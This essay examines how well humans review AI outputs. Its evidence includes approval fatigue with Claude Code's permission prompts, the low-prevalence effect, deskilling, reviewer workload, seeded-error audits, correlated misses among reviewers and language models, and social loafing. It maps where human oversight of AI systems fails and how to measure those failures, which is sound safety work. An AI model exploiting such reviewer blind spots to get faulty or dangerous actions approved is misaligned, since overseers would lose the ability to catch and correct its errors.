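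CO-OPS tested tiredness from two hours of self-paced reading, which is different from tiredness in the eleventh hour of a shift, so its results don't show that long working days are safe. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists working shifts of more than ten hours. Their reports contained major discrepancies, meaning disagreements with the final reading that could affect a patient, in 2% of cases from the last two hours and 1% of cases from earlier in the shift. In a second study, of 2.9 million examinations, radiologists had more major discrepancies on longer shifts and when they had more to read.

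### Approval as a habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

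A careful user would approve nearly all commands, because most are harmless, so that figure does not by itself show carelessness. In a better test, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers sessions in which one request had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

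The decline is consistent with a habit of approving that grows with every harmless request. But about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so habits formed during the session can explain only a small part of the failure. Testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers, and Anthropic does not report whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what, and they were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a file was destroyed.

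Anthropic published these results to support replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the check wrongly blocked acceptable commands in this experiment, so the catch rates alone don't show which performed better overall. The gap is still hard to dismiss, because the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the check let through.

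People approve some outputs more readily than others. When Claude Code presents a plan for a piece of work, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections will reflect taste rather than errors, but a plan gives users something to think about, which a single command seldom does.

Users who answer permission requests are operators rather than independent reviewers. Independent review of AI-written code usually comes later, when another programmer reads a pull request, the set of changes an author submits for inclusion in a project. Automating permission moves more of the human work to that stage. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, users of the automated check ship about 25% more pull requests than others. At Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, agents work overnight and engineers review the finished pull requests in the morning.

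The busiest programmers may have been the first to adopt the automated check, so the check may not have caused the whole increase. But if pull requests rise by 25% and reviewers' hours stay the same, reviewers have 20% less time for each pull request. Anthropic gives no catch rate for this later review, so its figures show how much code reaches reviewers but not how well they check it.

### When errors are rare

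The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it doesn't depend on tiredness. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task. Cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

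People can miss most targets of a kind that hardly ever appears. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. If this carries over to AI output, reviewers could be good at catching errors in general and still miss most errors of a rare kind.

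Searchers who rarely find anything may give up sooner, and may also demand stronger evidence before they call something a target. Sometimes part of the problem is that people get used to pressing the "nothing here" button and press it too quickly. An undo button can help them fix some of those mistakes. Researchers have had less success slowing people down, either by enforcing a delay before each answer or by using an eye tracker to show searchers which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. Neither method got rid of the effect.

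A more accurate AI system therefore makes its reviewers less effective, though not usually enough to cancel the benefit. Suppose the share of faulty outputs falls from 50% to 1% and the reviewers' miss rate rises from 10% to 40%. Faulty outputs that get past the reviewers then fall from 5% of all outputs to 0.4%. This is about a twelvefold reduction, but it would have been fiftyfold if the miss rate had not changed. The reviewers now miss two in every five faults, which matters if a single fault can do serious harm.

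Most of this evidence comes from tasks in which people look for objects in pictures. Checking an argument or a program takes more than spotting a shape, so the size of the effect could be quite different. The effect may still have contributed to the poor results of Anthropic's testers, whose sessions each contained only one dangerous command.

### Loss of skill over months

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, but their doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared the unassisted examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of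 the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the 19 doctors had 28 years of experience on average and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than AI could have caused the drop. The later patients included fewer women and more people under sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but they did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the system arrived, so the doctors may have had too much to do.

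A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors used AI in colonoscopy. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase and 27.2% in the last; three of them got better and three got worse. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the apparent improvement disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

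The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that people who work with AI may temporarily search less well without it, then recover once they stop using it. That would be more reassuring for training than for review, because most reviewers of AI output will go on using AI. The Norwegian trial was too small to exclude a modest loss, and it counted polyps by size, without confirming under a microscope that they were adenomas.

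Learning with AI from the start may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI performed better later, but it evaluated only six doctors. Loss of skill among reviewers is plausible enough to measure, but there is too little evidence to say how fast it happens or whether it lasts.

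### The arithmetic of volume

Two reviewers who each work six hours a day have 720 minutes between them. If 720 items arrive each day, they can spend one minute on each item, or 30 seconds per reading if both read everything. If breaks, writing down reasons and settling disagreements take up a quarter of the day, those figures fall to 45 seconds and about 22 seconds.

Whether a minute is enough depends on the work. The English mammogram readers took a median of 36 seconds per woman, but they were specialists who each had to read at least 5,000 cases a year. A reporter at Bergens Tidende may need two minutes to check a short summary of a story they wrote. At that rate, 720 summaries would take 24 hours, twice the time the two reviewers have.

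Naito (2026) generalizes this in *Flow-by-Flow*. Reviewers can examine everything properly only while *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items that arrive in a period, *L* is the reviewer time each item needs, and *C* is the reviewer time available. Beyond that point they must skip or skim items, so they catch a smaller share of the errors. Naito takes from an earlier paper the premise that if the overload persists, review becomes nominal, meaning that people still sign for the outputs but no longer really check them. *Flow-by-Flow* adds a calculation of how long an institution has before it reaches that point.

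If the load grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity grows by a constant amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity. If capacity stays fixed at *s* times the initial load, and the load grows at an annual rate *g*, the overload begins after ln(*s*)/ln(1 + *g*) years. Suppose our two reviewers are busy for only half of their day, so that *s* is 2, and the load grows by 30% a year. They will reach capacity after 2.6 years. Hiring a third reviewer would delay this by another year and a half. Halving the growth rate to 15% would delay it longer, since the original two reviewers could then handle the load for about five years.

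Naito limits the argument to work where errors can cause severe harm, no mechanical check can establish that an output is correct, a person or organisation answers for mistakes, and anyone may submit. Patent examination meets these conditions. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting, though one month is not enough to establish a growth rate. Many people who review AI outputs work in places the argument does not cover, such as a hospital whose caseload sets the number of scans, or a newspaper that decides how many articles to publish.

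The time an item needs is also less fixed than the formula suggests. Mammogram readers sped up by a quarter during long sessions with no measurable drop in the cancers they detected. Patent examiners seem less able to speed up without doing worse work. Naito cites research on promotions that cut the hours examiners get for each application. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. An institution would need to measure how far its own reviewers can speed up before their catch rate falls.

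I would expect most disagreement over the assumption that capacity grows slowly.

People can test an AI checker on planted errors without redoing all its work, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 dangerous commands, and such a test takes no more work as the number of outputs grows. This weakens Naito's argument that AI checkers do not solve the problem because someone must verify them. If automated checks let review capacity grow by a constant percentage, as the load does, the load will overtake capacity only if it grows at a higher rate. Somebody would still have to answer for outputs that no person had read, including errors of a kind that nobody thought to plant.

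An overloaded institution can still review some items properly and let the others wait, rather than review everything in name only. Naito proposes a fixed limit on review hours, with extra hurdles for people who submit unusually many or long documents. In a simulation with assumed values, this postponed the overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. Waiting is harder when the item is an action that an AI agent is about to take. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways multi-agent systems can fail.

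### Sampling, breaks and rotation

Reviewers who can't read everything carefully can focus on the items most likely to be wrong or to do harm. The table compares three ways for the two reviewers to spend their 720 minutes. The catch rates are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works.

| Plan | Items read | Time per item | Catch rate on items read | Share of all errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
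| Read everything quickly | 720 | 1 minute | 40% | 40% |
| Read a random fifth carefully | 144 | 5 minutes | 90% | 18% |
| Read the riskiest fifth carefully, if it contains 60% of the errors | 144 | 5 minutes | 90% | 54% |

Careful reading of the riskiest fifth beats quick reading of everything only if that fifth contains more than 44% of the errors. Errors are also more common in a well-chosen sample, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. Reviewers also need to read a few random items from the low-risk pile to find out whether the ranking works. Anthropic recommends a simple version of sampling by risk, in which the automated check handles routine commands and users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

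Whether to limit batch size depends on the task. Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50 requests, which favours short runs for quick approvals. Mammogram readers went through 200 cases with no measurable loss of performance. After a break, they called back more healthy women for a while, so frequent compulsory breaks could do harm. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting these readers choose when to stop. They also describe a trial in which airport screeners could work for up to an hour and take breaks when they wished. These screeners found as many simulated threats as colleagues on the usual 20-minute shifts.

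Rotation moves reviewers to other work before tiredness or habit sets in. It may reduce accuracy somewhat at each change, if other reviewers need time to settle in as mammogram readers do. It could also help preserve reviewers' skill if they do some of their other work without AI and someone scores it. A hospital could then notice a decline like the one in Poland before it had to rely on its doctors' unaided judgement.

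### Seeded errors

Airports routinely test baggage screeners with fake threats. A system called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take further training.

Planted targets may also help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Of 250 displays, 10% contained a T. Students found a larger share of these Ts when the researchers scattered another 50 displays through the task, each containing a T and followed by feedback. False alarms did not increase significantly. Earlier experiments, summarised in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual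 search performance*, found that bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also increased false alarms.

When students had to look for both T and O, they improved most on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed that planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes, without making them inspect more of the display. Planting misspelt names in AI summaries might therefore help reviewers notice misspelt names but not missing facts.

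The extra displays also greatly raised the share containing a T, from 10% to 25%. In an office where 1% of outputs are faulty, reaching even 10% would mean planting 100 faulty items for every 1,000 genuine ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

Seeded errors are more clearly useful for measurement. If reviewers find 30 of 40 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 75%. With so few seeds, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86%. Finding 300 of 400 would narrow it to between 71% and 79%. The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many genuine errors the reviewers missed. If they found 15, there were probably about 20 in total, of which they missed five. Someone must keep a list of the seeds and remove every one before release.

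This calculation works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the genuine ones. Suppose reviewers catch 82% of misspelt figures but 31% of errors involving the rules, as the workers tested by Beck and colleagues did. An auditor plants only misspelt figures in a set of documents with 100 genuine errors, of which 80 involve the rules and 20 are misspelt figures. The reviewers would catch about 82% of the planted errors but only 41% of the genuine ones. The auditor would wrongly conclude from the 41 genuine errors found that there were 50 in all and that nine remained, when 59 did.

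An auditor who knows which kinds of error occur can avoid this mistake by planting several kinds and calculating a catch rate for each. Errors reported by customers or later readers are good ones to plant, because they have already got past a reviewer. The planted errors must also look like ordinary work, or reviewers will learn to recognise the test. Planting errors can itself make reviewers more alert to similar ones, so the measured catch rate may not hold after the planting stops.

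Undercover testers also carry mock weapons through airport security, a check that does not depend on projected pictures. In one such operation, cited by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, screeners missed more than 70% of the mock knives, guns and explosives.

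## What a second reviewer adds, in numbers

Even a rested reviewer with a manageable workload misses some errors, so many institutions have a second person check the same output. How much this helps depends on how many errors each reviewer misses and on whether they miss the same ones.

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, and 200 of them contain a serious error. A reviewer who misses 30% of the errors lets 60 through. An equally good second reviewer then reads every output as well, and either reviewer can send one back for repair. If the second reviewer misses 30% of the 60 errors the first one missed, 18 get through, or 9% of the 200 (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). But those 60 errors are probably harder to catch than the rest, so more than 18 would get through.

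### The chance that both miss an error

Let *q* be the miss rate of each reviewer and *P* the chance that both miss a given error. Give each reviewer a score of 1 for every error they miss and 0 for every error they catch. Each reviewer's scores then average *q* and have a variance of *q*(1 − *q*). Let *r* be the correlation between the two sets of scores. It is 0 if the reviewers' misses are unrelated and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. By the definition of correlation,

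*r* = (*P* − *q*²) ÷ (*q*(1 − *q*)),

which rearranges to

*P* = *q*² + *r*·*q*(1 − *q*).

The term *q*² is the share of errors that both reviewers would miss if their misses were independent, and *r*·*q*(1 − *q*) is the extra share they both miss because they tend to miss the same errors. With *q* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.4, *P* is 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.174, so both reviewers miss about 35 of the 200 errors.

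| Who reviews | Miss rate *q* | Correlation *r* | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 0.30 | – | 60 |
| Two careful, independent reviewers | 0.30 | 0 | 18 |
| Two careful reviewers with overlapping misses | 0.30 | 0.4 | 35 |
| Two less careful reviewers with overlapping misses | 0.45 | 0.4 | 60 |

An independent second reviewer would catch 42 of the 60 errors that the first one missed. If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.4, the second catches only 25. That may still be worth the money, but together they do only as well as a single reviewer who misses 17% of errors.

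The last row assumes that each reviewer takes less care because the other is there. If both miss rates rise to 45%, the pair misses 0.2025 + 0.4 × 0.2475 = 0.30 of the errors. The institution pays for 20,000 readings and gets the same result as one careful reviewer doing 10,000. Even when the reviewers are independent, less care raises the number of errors that get through from 18 to about 40.

A second reviewer also adds false alarms. One reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of the 9,800 sound outputs would reject 490 of them. Two independent reviewers with the same error rate would wrongly reject about 955 between them, and somebody would have to sort those from the real errors.

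### Why people miss the same errors

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. This works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

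Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, while about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others tested whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot about 180 degrees. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so having the same teachers can't be the whole explanation. Experience didn't prevent them either, since the programmer with the most experience of such systems made several mistakes that others also made.

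The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had worked in computing for less than a year. Knight and Leveson concluded only that combining programs may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how such joint failures can arise without any contact between the programmers. Their explanation carries over to reviewers. Some errors are harder to spot than others, so let *θ* be the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses a particular error. Two reviewers who work separately both miss that error with probability *θ*². The average of *θ*² over all errors is the square of the average plus the variance, so

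*P* = *q*² + Var(*θ*).

The variance corresponds to *r*·*q*(1 − *q*) in the earlier formula. It is zero only if every error is equally hard to spot, which is rarely true.

In the running example, suppose that 150 of the 200 errors are easy and 50 are hard. Each reviewer misses 20 of the easy ones and 40 of the hard ones, or 60 in all. If they work separately, they will both miss about 3 easy errors (150 × 0.133²) and 32 hard ones (50 × 0.8²). The total is 35, the same as with a correlation of 0.4, although neither reviewer has influenced the other. A third reviewer of the same kind would reduce it only to 26. If all the errors had been equally hard, three reviewers would have all missed only about five.

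Different people checking a program find the same faults hard. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, analysed an experiment in which computer science students looked for 16 planted faults in two railway signalling programs. Twenty-seven students read the code, and 36 ran tests on it. The average reader missed 43% of the faults. From the share of readers who missed each fault, Littlewood and colleagues estimated that two readers would both miss 24% of them, compared with 18% if their misses had been independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.26 between two readers' misses, and the figure for two testers is about 0.29.

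A reader paired with a tester did better. Together they would miss 19% of the faults, slightly fewer than the 21% expected if their misses were independent, which gives a correlation of about −0.07. The two methods had different weaknesses. For example, 15% of readers missed one particular fault, while 94% of testers missed it.

In the running example, a correlation of 0.26 would let 29 errors through, and one of −0.07 would let 15 through. Sixteen faults are too few to determine the exact correlations, and another kind of work would give different ones. But Littlewood and colleagues also proved, more generally, that if two readers would do as well as two testers, one reader and one tester do better than either pair. An editor could apply this to AI news summaries by having one person compare each sentence with the story, while another reads the story first and lists what a summary should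 contain.

### Shared documents and shared AI assistants

Reviewers' errors are correlated partly because some cases are hard, and partly because reviewers share training and documents. Adding more reviewers with the same training or documents does not remove the errors that the training or documents cause.

An AI assistant can have the same effect. Suppose both reviewers use an assistant that fails to flag 40 of the 200 errors, and both accept those outputs as a result. Of the other 160 errors, each reviewer independently misses 20. Each still has a miss rate of 30%, but together they miss about 43 errors, and adding a third reviewer with the same assistant would still leave at least 40.

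Giving the reviewers assistants from different companies may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, against about 13% for random choice.

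Tempting wrong options, which would attract people too, probably explain some of this agreement. Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. But one model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, so better assistants may make fewer errors without those errors becoming more independent.

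Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while *r* describes whether they go wrong on the same items. Both matter for review. When two reviewers get the same item wrong, they have a disagreement to discuss, and so a reason to look again, only if their answers differ.

Experiments with AI-written programs measure joint failure more directly. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to draw the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them. Other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. Of the 158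 pairs in which the programs came from different agent systems and both failed at least once, 87 had two programs that failed in exactly the same cases.

Combining the programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three programs vote, the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the gain expected if their failures were independent, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest value a problem allows, where a second opinion would be most useful.

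A human reviewer can also share blind spots with the AI system that produced the work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes measuring this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by their miss rate on errors planted by someone else. If a reviewer misses 45% of the system's errors but 30% of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio near 1 would suggest that the reviewer's judgement is independent of the system's, provided both sets contain the same kinds of error. Ghanem predicts that the ratio will be higher when reviewers see the machine's verdict before recording their own, but has not tested this.

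### Estimating the errors that both missed

Two reviewers who keep separate lists of the errors they find can estimate how many errors they both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a quarter of the fish in a second catch are marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

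For reviewers, let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers of errors that each finds and *m* the number that both find. The second reviewer found *m* of the first reviewer's *n*₁ errors, so their catch rate seems to be *m*/*n*₁. Dividing *n*₂ by that rate gives the estimated total number of errors:

*N* = *n*₁·*n*₂/*m*.

If the two reviewers in the running example are independent, each finds 140 errors, and 98 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 140 × 140 ÷ 98 = 200, which is correct. Together they find 182 different errors and miss 18.

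With a correlation of 0.4, each reviewer still finds 140 errors, but 115 appear on both lists. The estimate falls to 140 × 140 ÷ 115, or about 170. The two lists contain 165 different errors, so the institution would conclude that about 5 remain when the true number is about 35.

The estimate is too optimistic because it treats the errors that the first reviewer found as typical. They are easier to find than average, and the second reviewer catches 82% of them but only 42% of the errors that the first reviewer missed. Anything that leads reviewers to find the same errors increases the overlap between their lists and makes the review look more complete than it is. When reviewers look for different things, their lists overlap less, and the estimate of remaining errors may be too high.

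An institution can't detect the mistake from the lists alone. If two reviewers each list 140 errors and 115 appear on both lists, the reviewers could be independent and the total 170 errors, but a correlation of 0.4 and a total of 200 errors would fit equally well. The institution needs to know either the correlation or the total number of errors to work out the other. Nogueira and colleagues could measure how much failures overlapped because they knew how many tests they had run.

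Institutions can plant errors to measure how often two reviewers miss the same ones. Suppose an auditor plants 40 errors and each reviewer misses 12. If their misses were independent, about 4 errors would get past both reviewers. If 7 get past both, the correlation between their misses is about 0.4, though 40 errors are too few for more than a rough estimate.

Estimating easy and hard errors separately would also help, but only if reviewers could tell them apart. Even then, the estimate would be less precise for hard errors, because the two reviewers find so few of the same ones. In the earlier example with 50 hard errors, each reviewer finds 10, and 2 of those are the same, which gives the correct estimate of 50. An overlap of 1 would have given 100, and an overlap of 3 would have given 33.

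### Agreement and override rates

Institutions that don't know how many outputs contain errors often report their reviewers' agreement rate instead. This rate is almost always high when errors are rare, and it would be 100% if both reviewers approved everything without reading it. If the two reviewers never reject a sound output and have a correlation of 0.4, they disagree on only 50 of the 10,000 outputs, so they agree 99.5% of the time.

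Cohen's kappa is a statistic that allows for agreement by chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of outputs on which the reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each rejected the same number of outputs at random, then

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Each reviewer in the example rejects 1.4% of the outputs, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.014² + 0.986², or 0.9724. Kappa is then (0.995 − 0.9724) ÷ 0.0276, or about 0.82, which most researchers would call very strong agreement.

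If the same reviewers missed errors independently, they would disagree on 84 outputs and kappa would fall to 0.70, but they would let through only 18 errors instead of 35. If they missed exactly the same 60 errors, kappa would be 1 and all 60 would get through. Choosing the pair with the highest kappa would therefore mean choosing the one that catches the fewest errors.

A low kappa is still useful. If two reviewers often disagree about whether an output is acceptable, at least one of them is often wrong, or their instructions are unclear. But a high kappa can mean either that both are right or that both make the same mistakes.

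AI systems can also agree on wrong answers. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,199 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight different set-ups. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups chose the same topic, but human coders had chosen a different one. Keeping only the questions on which all eight agreed raised the main set-up's measured accuracy from 70% to 79%. About one in five of the unanimous answers therefore still differed from the human coding, although some of those differences may be the coders' mistakes.

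Another common figure is the override rate, the share of a machine's outputs that a reviewer rejects or changes. It doesn't show whether the reviewer rejected the right outputs. In the running example, a reviewer who rejects 200 outputs at random has an override rate of 2%, the same as the error rate, but catches only about four errors. A careful reviewer who catches 140 errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound outputs has an override rate of 6.3%.

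Ghanem includes the override rate in a list of conditions for effective human review, each with an indicator that an auditor can check:

| Condition | What it requires | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer can do the task unaided and regularly practises doing so | Unaided catch rate on planted faults |
| Time | The decision can wait as long as a competent reviewer needs | Median review time compared with the time available; length of the queue |
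| Information | The reviewer can see the evidence, where it came from and how uncertain the machine is | Missing fields in decision records |
| Judgement before verdict | The reviewer records a judgement before seeing the machine's | Share of decisions with such a record; rate of disagreement |
| Vigilance | The reviewer meets planted faults and varying reliability | Catch rate on planted faults over time; override rate compared with the machine's measured error rate |
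| Organisational independence | The reviewer and the person accountable work outside the team that builds or runs the model | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest |
| Authority to halt | Someone can stop the system before it does harm | Time taken to stop it in drills |

Ghanem compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That conclusion is fair after 10,000 outputs but not after 50, because with an error rate of 2% there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 is faulty. Even with enough outputs, the comparison can reveal a reviewer who approves everything but not one who rejects the wrong outputs. An auditor can detect both by measuring the catch rate on planted faults and counting false alarms.

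Ghanem's indicators come from earlier research and argument, and nobody has yet tested whether institutions that score well on them catch more errors. The indicators also apply to one reviewer at a time, so two reviewers could each meet all seven conditions and still miss the same errors. An institution that pays for a second reviewer should also record how many planted faults both reviewers miss.

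## What checkers do when they know someone else checks

Two reviewers who each relax because the other is there can let through as many errors as one careful reviewer. In early experiments on this effect, known as social loafing, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others joined in. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), loafing is worse when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a colleague is good at the job, and when one person's work merely duplicates another's. All three conditions can be present when two reviewers check the same output.

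A colleague can also make people work harder. They may compete if others can see their individual results, or try to make up for a partner who is doing badly. Reviewers who know about each other may also guess what a colleague will find, or defer to one who outranks them. Adding a second reviewer is therefore different from adding a backup machine part. A pump runs just as well with another beside it, and if the two fail independently, engineers can multiply their probabilities of failure to get the chance that both fail.

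### Sagan on redundancy

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Much of his argument also applies to people who review AI outputs.

Sagan's first concern was the common-cause error, which he calls a common-mode error, where an added component can introduce a fault that disables the whole system. Ghaffarzadegan explains this in *How a System Backfires* with Sagan's example of an aircraft. Each extra engine makes it less likely that all the engines stop, but more likely that one catches fire and destroys the plane. Similarly, an extra guard might be working for the attackers, and an extra reviewer who can edit an output might introduce a mistake after everyone else has approved it.

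Sagan also expected guards to shirk, which is also called social loafing. The design researcher Don Norman gives a possible example from NASA in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). The Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because some switches were upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers made each less thorough, but they may instead have all relied on the same misleading document.

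The third danger is overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take more risks, as when drivers wearing seat belts go faster. Newspaper editors who add a second checker might feel safe enough to publish twice as many AI summaries, which would leave each checker half as much time per summary.

How much shirking it takes to cancel the benefit of an extra guard depends on the assumptions. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everybody's effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a proportional loss is more plausible, with each added guard reducing everybody's effectiveness by 15%, or perhaps only 5%, of its current level. If guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, the effectiveness of the whole force is:

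| Guards | Each addition costs 15 points | Each addition costs 15% | Each addition costs 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in every column, so Sagan's arithmetic is a better argument against adding a fifth reviewer than against adding a second. Bunn noted that nobody had published the data needed to choose between the assumptions, and that a larger force has advantages, such as enough people to require two at every critical step.

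Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's mechanisms. In the simulation, common-cause errors could make extra guards counterproductive, while shirking wasted effort and made those errors worse. The simulation was built mostly on Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows what follows from them but not whether real guards behave that way.

### Two people watching one machine

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone to monitor an automated system. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events. The experiment did not directly measure how closely each person monitored the system, so it can't show whether crew members monitored less closely or simply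 missed the same things.

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) tested whether people check an automated system less when they believe someone else is checking it too. The 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant while doing two other tasks. An automated system made 144 diagnoses, and participants could click to see the data behind each one. Those who were solely responsible fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, while those who believed a partner was checking the same diagnoses fully checked 85.

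Together, two partners covered 125 diagnoses, not significantly more than one person working alone. If both had checked as often as the solo participants and chosen their checks independently, they would have covered about 137. The automation made no mistakes during the experiment, so these figures measure how much people checked, not how many errors they caught.

Cymek then tested a remedy in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), using a similar task in which the automation did sometimes fail. Some participants worked alone. Others worked with a partner and expected the researchers to evaluate only the team's performance. They made fewer checks than the solo participants and found 25% fewer failures. Their combined results were no better than one person's. A third group also had partners but expected feedback on their individual performance after the experiment. They did about as well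 as people working alone, so their teams found more failures than a single person.

### One person checking after another

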